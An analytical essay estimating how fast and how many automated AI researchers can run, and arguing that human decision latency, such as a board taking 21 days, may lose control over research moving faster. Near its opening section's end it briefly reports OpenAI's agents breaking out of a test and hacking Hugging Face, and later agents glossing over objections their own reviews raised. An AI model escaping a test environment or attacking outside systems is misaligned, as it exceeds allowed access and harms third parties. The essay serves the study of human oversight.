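# Serial speed and parallel copies of automated AI researchers, and the time humans take to decide

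## The gap between machine research speed and human decision time

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the science and engineering that improves AI systems. This work includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training new models, and the leading AI companies already give a large share of it to their own models. People at those companies still decide what to train, what to deploy and when to stop. Those decisions take time because people have to read reports, ask for more tests and wait for meetings. If research gets much faster but decisions don't, more will have changed between when people study a situation and when their decision takes effect.

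A hypothetical company has just trained a new model. A small team has tried it, and the head of research asks the board to let every research group use it. The board reads the safety evidence, sends back questions, meets, and answers after an assumed 21 days. During that time, the research groups keep running many copies of the previous model, which write code, launch experiments and search for better ways to train the next one.

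The decision to use a model more widely inside a company is the one that feeds back into the research, even though it sounds less important than public release. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the board approves wider use, the next advances will probably come faster.

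### Speed, copies and latency

An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of an AI researcher with little or no human help. Its serial speed is how many times faster than a person one instance (a running copy of the model) completes a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If a person needs ten hours to trace a fault through a program, following each clue to the next, and an instance needs one hour, its serial speed on that task is 10. Parallel copies are instances of the same model working at the same time. A hundred copies can trace a hundred unrelated faults at once, but they may be no faster than one copy at a long argument whose steps must be done in order.

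Decision latency, the human side of the gap, is the time from the first sign that a decision is needed until the decision takes effect. In the example, the request is the first sign and the permission takes effect the day the board gives it, so the latency is 21 days. If the testers had known a week before the request that everyone would want the model, the latency would be 28 days.

The board is a human in the loop: the action waits until a person approves it. A human on the loop watches while the action goes ahead and can stop it. With a human on the loop, a stop that takes 21 days to arrange lets through 21 days of work. Delay also matters with a human in the loop, though it can look harmless or even prudent because the action can't go ahead without approval. Only that action waits, while other research continues and changes what the action means.

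In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the training and experiments analysed in OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing hardware allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. One week at one company is thin evidence, but the reason for the shift is general. Computing capacity is valuable, so researchers who aren't allowed to use it for one model find another use for it.

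Latency also differs from throughput, the number of items people can review in a given time. Much of the worry about human oversight is about throughput. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as the company's model, Claude, produces it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

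A company can increase throughput by hiring. With ten times as many reviewers, perhaps 500 transcripts a week would reach a person. The argument that follows is about latency, which adding people does not always reduce. Ten times as many directors would not cut the board's response time from 21 days to two, and might well lengthen it. A backlog does add to latency, because every item in it has to wait, but the board in the example has only one question to answer and still needs 21 days.

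### The argument in premises

Experts were already separating two concerns about automated research at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. As Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe them in *When AI Builds AI*, one is that people will understand and control less of the research process, and the other is that they will have less time to notice, understand and intervene. The concern about time can be put as an argument with three premises:

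1. A company can speed up automated researchers and copy them, and doing so makes its AI improve faster.
2. The people who must approve the work cannot speed up or multiply their own deliberation to the same degree.
3. An approval governs the work only if it comes while the answer can still change the outcome.

If all three hold, then once research moves fast enough relative to the time humans take to decide, human approval no longer controls the research. The board still meets and votes, but it is approving what has already happened.

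The premises do not fix that ratio, so almost everything depends on magnitudes. Premise 1 can be tested against estimates of serial speed and of the number of copies. Chan and colleagues think that, once models reach expert level at today's running costs, the computing capacity a single leading company already has could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Premise 1 also requires the extra labour to produce progress, which it might not if copies duplicate each other's work, or if experiments and long training runs limit the speed of research however many researchers there are. Premise 2 can be tested against records of how long boards, safety reviewers and regulators actually take, and against any evidence that AI assistance lets people decide sooner without deciding worse. Together, these give an estimate of how much AI progress happens while one decision is pending, which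 can be compared with premise 3.

Premise 3 is partly about what "approval" means, and it is easy to accept too quickly. A decision can formally remain open after the board has lost some of its power to affect the outcome. In the example, the company may have trained the model further during the 21 days, so that the safety evidence describes an earlier version. The research groups may have used the old model to build a successor, leaving the board to rule on a model nobody wants any more. The small team's results may already be in the company's code and training data, and a refusal would not remove them. Even so, a refusal on day 21 would prevent thousands of further uses of the model. The board can therefore govern the outcome to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much of what it cared about on day 0 it can still affect on day 21.

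A remedy could act on any of these premises. A company can slow the research (premise 1), help people decide faster (premise 2), or have the board decide before the question arises, so that approval comes in time (premise 3).

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The argument assumes automated researchers, which companies do not yet have in the full sense. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

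Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, had reached at least the next level down, where the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found none of its measured work at the top level, where an AI system would identify a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it with no human involvement.

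The 26% figure needs careful interpretation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 items. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic used its own models to measure how much it relies on them. The figure also counts tasks rather than progress. If people keep the few choices that matter most, AI could lead a quarter of the work but contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. Such errors would probably affect the February and August figures alike, so the steepness of the rise is better evidence than the level.

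OpenAI measured how often its agents succeed. In its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated the proportion of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write the software that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

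These are averages over single tasks, and a research programme strings many tasks together. An agent that fails half the time on an afternoon's work cannot run a laboratory, but it can still speed one up, because a researcher can run several agents in parallel and keep the attempts that work. Infobae reported that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times (*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement was about twice the earlier rate (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

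The work people still do is mostly judgement. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited every central idea they named to a person, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This is reassuring about who is in charge, but it also means that the human part of the work increasingly consists of decisions, which take time.

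### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, use a historical thought experiment to consider how much worse people's decisions become when events speed up but people do not. They ask the reader to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this tenfold acceleration, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

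In this compressed history, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to persuade his captain. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and thought a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

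The difficulty comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thinking, learning and conversation stay roughly as fast as before and many institutions keep rigid schedules. If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, nothing would be lost, because the same events would just happen sooner. Their second version of the experiment isolates the asymmetry: technology changes as much as it really did between 1925 and 2025, over the full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

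With a tenfold acceleration, as much would change during the board's 21 days as used to change in about seven months. The board would have to answer in roughly two days for no more to change while it deliberates than before.

The factor of ten is a supposition about technology in general, not an estimate for any company. MacAskill and Moorhouse do argue, however, that advanced AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, but they allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology as a whole very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The board's problem requires only faster AI research, where much of the work is digital and the main physical delays are experiments and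 training runs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might significantly speed up human decisions, but they still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast people can decide. That seems right for a board, whose members have to understand an answer before they can take responsibility for it. We would need data to know how much of the 21 days goes to understanding the answer and how much to waiting for a meeting.

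Nobody in 1962 could slow events down, but the board can, because the company can switch off the machines that run its automated researchers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued.

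## Estimating how fast automated researchers think and how many can run

The company in the example can switch its automated researchers off for the 21 days or leave them on. To choose sensibly, the board needs at least a rough idea of how much work they would get through. Language models reason by writing, one token at a time (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word), so tokens offer a way to compare a model's thinking with a person's. The calculation has four steps:

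1. Choose a number of tokens to stand for one researcher-day, meaning eight hours of a skilled person's work.
2. Find how many tokens per second one instance generates.
3. Multiply that speed by the 86,400 seconds in a day and divide by the tokens in a researcher-day. This gives the researcher-days that one instance gets through per calendar day.
4. Divide the number of tokens the company can generate in a day, across all its instances, by the tokens in a researcher-day. This gives the size of the workforce in researcher-equivalents.

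### One instance over 21 days

Suppose a researcher-day is 500,000 tokens and an instance generates 100 tokens per second. If it never pauses, it writes 8.64 million tokens a day, or about 17 researcher-days. Over the board's 21 days, it does 363 researcher-days of work, which would take a person working five days a week nearly a year and a half.

The figure of 17 includes a factor of three for working hours, because the instance runs 24 hours a day and the person works eight. Per hour of work, the instance is 5.8 times as fast, which is its serial speed in the strict sense. A chain of reasoning that takes a person ten hours takes the instance about an hour and three quarters. Decision latency is measured in calendar days, so 17 is the right figure to compare with the board's delay.

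The answer depends heavily on step 1. With the speed held at 100 tokens per second:

| Tokens per researcher-day | Researcher-days per calendar day | Researcher-days in 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 173 | 3,629 |
| 500,000 | 17 | 363 |
| 5,000,000 | 1.7 | 36 |

The top row is ten years of work and the bottom row is about seven working weeks. In the bottom row, the instance works only 0.58 times as fast as a person per hour, and it gets more done overall only because it runs around the clock.

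Chan and colleagues took the middle figure from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks first published in November 2024. Models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens on the tasks in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives the other two rows.

The RE-Bench figure is a weak basis for the estimate, partly because the models are old. It also measures how much models wrote in up to eight hours, which may differ a lot from how much they would need to write to match eight hours of a person's work. If the runs lasted the full eight hours, the models averaged fewer than 20 tokens per second. Models generate text faster than that, so the agents presumably spent much of the time running code and waiting for experiments. The 17-fold figure therefore applies only to uninterrupted thinking.

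More recent evidence on token use is patchy and mixed. Towards AI's *TAI #202*, a newsletter from April 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same set of benchmarks. If the tokens in a researcher-day fell by 40%, the 17 researcher-days per day would rise to 29. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day. Around the middle of that range, an instance would do only three or four researcher-days per day.

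Neither source measured frontier research. METR (2026) cautioned in July that the tasks in AI research benchmarks often don't reflect work at the frontier, and that most of these benchmarks report no human baseline, or one only at 8 or 40 hours. For difficult research, where a model tries things, fails and backtracks, the upper half of Chan and colleagues' token range seems more likely. The company in the example could narrow the range better than any outsider, because it has logs of the tokens its agents use on real tasks and can ask its staff how long those tasks used to take.

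Generation speed is much less uncertain than the number of tokens per researcher-day. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, at 52.8 tokens per second, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed, or about 132. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, Opus 5 would do about 9 researcher-days of work per calendar day in standard mode and 23 in fast mode. Over 21 days, that comes to about 192 researcher-days in standard mode and 479 in fast mode. This difference of a factor of 2.5 is small compared with the factor of 100 between the low and high estimates of tokens per researcher-day.

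### What limits the speed of one instance

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the period when Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the standard AI chips, explains why comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons doesn't show how fast an AI thinks. An AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, from which some people wrongly infer that an AI must think millions of times faster than a person.

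A chip needs many ticks to do any useful thinking. The A100 takes about 30 ticks to read from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 to read from the next nearest. The basic operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together. Because of these and other delays, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even a small matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to make good use of the chip.

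A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. The model has to do all 200 multiplications to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds at 100 microseconds each. It can't start the next token until that one is finished, so one chain of text is limited to about 50 tokens per second. The chip can work on many other requests in the same 20 milliseconds, so buying more chips lets a company run many more chains but does much less to speed up any one of them.

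The speed of Opus 5 is very close to that older limit. This is partly coincidence, since both the chips and the models have changed. But it suggests that developers have used much of the improvement in hardware to run larger models and serve more users, and comparatively little to increase speed.

Long tasks also slow a model down, because it has to read a stored record of the text so far to generate each new token. Epoch AI notes that when the text is long, speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data. A research project that runs for days accumulates a lot of text, so automated researchers may run more slowly than the advertised speeds.

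These limits could all change. A model with fewer layers generates text faster, though the quality is usually somewhat lower. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the essay that hardware with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a model could run a million times faster than the brain. But the engineer estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times more silicon this way, and another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross such an area. A board doesn't need to plan for a millionfold speed-up. A new generation of chips that makes each instance several times faster is much more plausible, and the company would know about it well before it arrived.

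### How many researcher-equivalents the hardware supports

Step 4 uses the company's daily token capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion (10^13) tokens a day. Dividing this by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day gives 20 million researchers. Their full range of 50,000 to 5 million tokens per researcher-day gives between 2 million and 200 million researchers. The "millions" in the main text of their paper is the cautious end of that range. If the first expert-level model needed ten times as much compute per token as today's models, the workforce would be a tenth of the size.

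Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI, which published *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated the token capacity in two ways:

- **From hardware.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
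- **From use.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for software developers' use of the models, that is about 20 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI combined these into a median of 19 trillion. It then estimated the number of tokens in a working day, again in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 80 million workers, but it treats a token of human thought as equal in value to a token from GPT-5. The second used the software tasks described above, which avoids that assumption by comparing tokens with finished work, and gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

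The central estimates of 7 million and 20 million are within a factor of three of each other, but this agreement is only limited support for them because they use the same method and concern the same company's hardware. An older calculation, which Tom Davidson presented in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, started from training hardware instead. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a toy example of an AI able to do all of an AI lab's research. The chips that had trained it could run 40 million forward passes per second, where a forward pass is the computation that produces one token. That is about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, a third of Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI. Davidson acknowledged that the first such system might need a thousand passes to match one second of human work. Even then, the chips would supply the equivalent of 40,000 people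 working around the clock.

Comparing chips with brains gives a much lower number. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which is very uncertain, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 matched only about 100,000 brains. The token method seems the better guide because it is at least an attempt to measure work done, whereas the brain comparison measures only arithmetic. Even 100,000 would be a very large research staff, since Epoch AI estimated the total staff of all the frontier AI companies, including non-researchers, at around 10,000.

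Counting the tokens a model reads can greatly inflate these estimates, because a model reads far more than it writes and only the writing corresponds to new thinking. Epoch AI checked its figure of 19 trillion against the 35 trillion tokens a day that it says Google's models "generated". But its footnote gives the underlying figure as 980 trillion tokens "processed" in a month, which would normally include text the models read.

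The difference between tokens processed and tokens generated is greatest for agents, because an agent usually rereads its task history at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps, reading a 100,000-token history and writing 1,000 tokens at each, processes about 10 million tokens and generates 100,000. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, counting the tokens processed would credit the agent with 20 researcher-days of work when it had written only a fifth of a day's worth.

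Prices reflect the difference too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists developer prices of $40 per million tokens the model writes, $8 per million it reads, and $0.20 per million it rereads from storage.

The estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents already includes the speed of each instance. At 100 tokens per second, a capacity of 10 trillion tokens a day supports about 1.16 million instances running at once, and each does 17 researcher-days of work per day, for a total of about 20 million. Treating the 20 million as copies that each work 17 times faster than a person would count speed twice and give nearly 350 million researchers, 17 times too many.

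### The price of speed

A company can't maximise both the speed of its automated researchers and the number of copies, because both use the same chips. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory, and it can use each fetch for many requests at once. Requests run faster in a small batch than in a large one, but a small batch leaves much of the chip's capacity idle. In the A100 timings, a tiny multiplication finished about twenty times sooner than one large enough to keep the chip busy, but it did very little computation.

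The prices of fast modes give a rough idea of the exchange rate between speed and number of copies. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison 2026). Anthropic described it as 2.5 times faster. By November, Anthropic was offering up to 2.5 times the speed on Fable 5.2 for twice the standard price, $80 instead of $40.

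Prices include profit margins and need not follow costs closely. But suppose that they do, and that a company with a capacity of 10 trillion tokens a day moves everything to fast mode. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, and with a standard speed of 100 tokens per second:

| Serving mode | Instances at once | Researcher-days per day, each | Total researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,160,000 | 17 | 20 million |
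| Fast, at twice the price | 231,000 | 43 | 10 million |
| Fast, at six times the price | 77,000 | 43 | 3.3 million |

At November's prices, the company would give up four fifths of its copies and half its total labour to make each remaining copy 2.5 times faster. At February's prices, it would have given up five sixths of its labour for the same speedup. In those nine months, fast serving went from being too expensive for regular use to something a company might use routinely. The middle row is close to a scenario of 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

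In practice a company would mix the two. Most research work can wait a few hours, but a few chains of reasoning delay everything else and are worth speeding up. Running one instance in fast mode for the board's full 21 days would cost about $36,000 in output tokens at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with about $7,000 at standard speed. In that time, it would finish a line of thought that would otherwise take more than seven weeks. The extra $29,000 would be a small expense for a company that already spends heavily on compute.

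The number of copies also grows when models become cheaper to run. In Davidson's example, if an AI can do all the work of a researcher, making it ten times more efficient turns a workforce of 30 million into one of 300 million without any new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Any headcount for automated researchers therefore goes out of date quickly, and a board should ask how recent it is.

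### What OpenAI's researchers run

Actual use is far below these ceilings, though it is climbing quickly. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. That was 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae. The August and October figures have slightly different denominators, so the rise between them is less certain than the rise since May.

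An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of running time, or just under two agents running around the clock for each researcher. Use varies through the day and across the staff. More than 10% of researchers peak at 16 or more agents at once, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In OpenAI's September report, these peaks include subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. Among all OpenAI staff who used its coding agent, Codex, the top 1% were already generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day in June, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

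A thousand researchers running just under two agents each keep about 1,900 instances active on average. Both that number and the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform are far below the 1.16 million instances that 10 trillion tokens a day could support. Much of the token capacity goes to customers, and people still have to assign the agents work and check the results. If models became good enough to need less supervision, a company could increase its number of automated researchers many times over within days by moving capacity from customers to research, without waiting for new chips.

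Running time doesn't measure how fast agents work or how much they produce. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that 3.1 agent-workdays is only the total time that agents were running, though it may sound like three extra researchers. Three agents running side by side for eight hours give about the same total whether each is faster or slower than a person.

A survey in OpenAI's November report allows a very loose estimate of what those hours are worth. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten that made this trade would lose four people, and the remaining six would run about 34 agent-workdays a day. They therefore seem to value roughly nine agent-workdays as highly as one colleague's day, which makes each agent-workday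 worth about a ninth of a researcher-day. The trade was hypothetical, the calculation combines an average with a median, and a team would presumably give up its least productive members first. At 100 tokens per second and 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, eight hours of uninterrupted generation should hold nearly six researcher-days, some 50 times more than the survey answers imply.

Some of that gap is time spent waiting for experiments and for people. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs an answer at midnight may sit idle until morning, however fast it generates text.

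Much of the remaining work fails, and a crude way to correct for this is to multiply the estimate by the success rate. At October's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, a company would need about three attempts per success, and the 17 researcher-days per day would fall to about six. This correction works only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded and if failures are random. If the agent fails at the same kinds of task every time, more attempts don't help.

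Success varies a great deal by kind of task. According to TechRadar, the agents' success rate between August and October was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. iXBT also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating the environments in which models train and take tests. A single conversion from tokens to researcher-days can't fit all of these, but the board's staff could make a separate estimate for each kind of work. For some kinds, the number of researcher-equivalents would be zero because, as Epoch AI notes, people can still do many tasks that models cannot do with any amount of compute.

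Open-ended research may be one of them for now. In August 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described an experiment that gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing budget, and six days. By the token calculation, six days is enough for about a hundred researcher-days of thought. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the logs contain evidence of more basic problems. The agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both stopped hours before the deadline, with more than half of their budget for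 running models unspent.

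## Why more copies are not the same as more speed

A company that wants more research done during the board's 21 days can run more instances or make each one faster. These options differ when some steps need the results of others. An instance that runs for ten days can use everything it found in the first nine on the tenth. Ten instances running for one day write as many tokens, but they all start from the same point, without those earlier results to build on.

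### A worked project

Suppose the research groups in the example want a better way to train the next model. The project has three stages, timed here for an instance that works at a person's pace:

1. Find out why the current method stalls. This takes 10 days, because each clue leads to the next.
2. Test 40 possible fixes. Each test takes one day, and no test depends on another.
3. Combine the fixes that worked, and remove the faults that appear when they run together. This takes another 10 days, again in order.

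One instance needs 60 days. Ten copies can share the tests and finish stage 2 in four days, so the project takes 24. Forty copies bring it down to 21, and beyond that extra copies have nothing to do. Making the instances faster shortens every stage:

| Copies | Days at a person's pace | Days at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 21 | 2.1 |

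Ten copies finish the project 2.5 times sooner than one. A single instance that is ten times faster finishes it ten times sooner.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in order and *N* machines share the rest, the work goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*s*. Kale (2019), in *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture*, gives the example of a program that is 99% parallel and runs only about 50 times faster on 100 machines. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to science. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that build on each other, adding agents can make the whole at most ten times faster. The 90/10 split is a supposition, and agents that got through the chain of insights faster would raise the cap.

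The table assumes that the instances spend all their time thinking. Suppose instead that 5 of the 21 days on the shortest path go to training runs, which take as long however fast the instance thinks. A tenfold increase in serial speed then cuts the other 16 days to 1.6, and the project takes 6.6 days instead of 2.1. The share of time that faster thinking can't shorten may be much larger. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent several weeks looking for better model designs, with about 90% of the time going to training runs or waiting in a queue for hardware. Thinking ten times faster would have shortened that project by only about 9%. The agent could run only one job at a time, though, so letting it run several at once on more hardware would probably have removed some of the waiting.

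### The scarcer of two inputs

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds this limit into a model of technological progress in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them.

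Extra researchers therefore help only as far as they can divide the research into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Examples include software that coordinates teams of agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. Without such tools, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes.

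In the model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a company has a million researcher-equivalents but can coordinate only 50,000, it gets the output of 50,000 until its tools improve.

Standard growth models include diminishing returns but no such ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, raises the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so each doubling of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times faster, however many there already are. They mention that this could fail if a fast-growing AI workforce does the easily divided tasks first, leaving less for those added later to do in parallel.

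Whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion then depends partly on how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell sets out three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard prediction survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

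Forecasters usually compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown, and take faster improvement in algorithms as a sign that an explosion is likely. Trammell thinks that evidence is no longer enough. In the past, a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than any difficulty in using them together, so we can probably learn little about the ceiling from the historical record.

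These cases concern long-term growth. For a single 21-day decision, how close the company already is to its ceiling matters more. If it is close, moving a million more instances from customers to research might change little.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling. The first is that experiments have serial depth: parts of every training run must wait for earlier parts. With more chips, a company can do more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. The second is that a million researchers must coordinate, so that their plans don't repeat each other and they learn from one another's results.

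*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) gives a small example of how coordination slows parallel work. Its agents plan routes that must not collide. They can search for routes at the same time, but they have to find a conflict before they can repair it, so the work proceeds in rounds, each lasting as long as its slowest search. With three agents, searching in parallel was 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast as doing the same searches one after another. With six, it was 2.5 times as fast.

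### Copies that share the same biases

Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same trained parameters and background information as the others, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when machines take over research from people.

Identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually use further training to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but thinks AI teams are much less diverse today.

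Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) supports him. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies, each with a different and deliberately vague starting point, reached 0.97 after a further five days. When Anthropic left out the different starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Giving each copy a different vague starting point takes very little effort, so some of the sameness may be easy to fix.

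Copies can also interfere with each other when they have no way to divide a task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the extra 15 agents did not help. Carlini solved the problem by having an established compiler handle most of the files in each attempt. The agents then hit different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

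### Attempts to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period helps to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later discoveries. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate work or slow each other down, and how far better coordination tools postpone that point.

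Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment as of early December 2026. The work on NanoGPT did not vary the number of agents. METR measured progress against money spent. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the training steps needed from a human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

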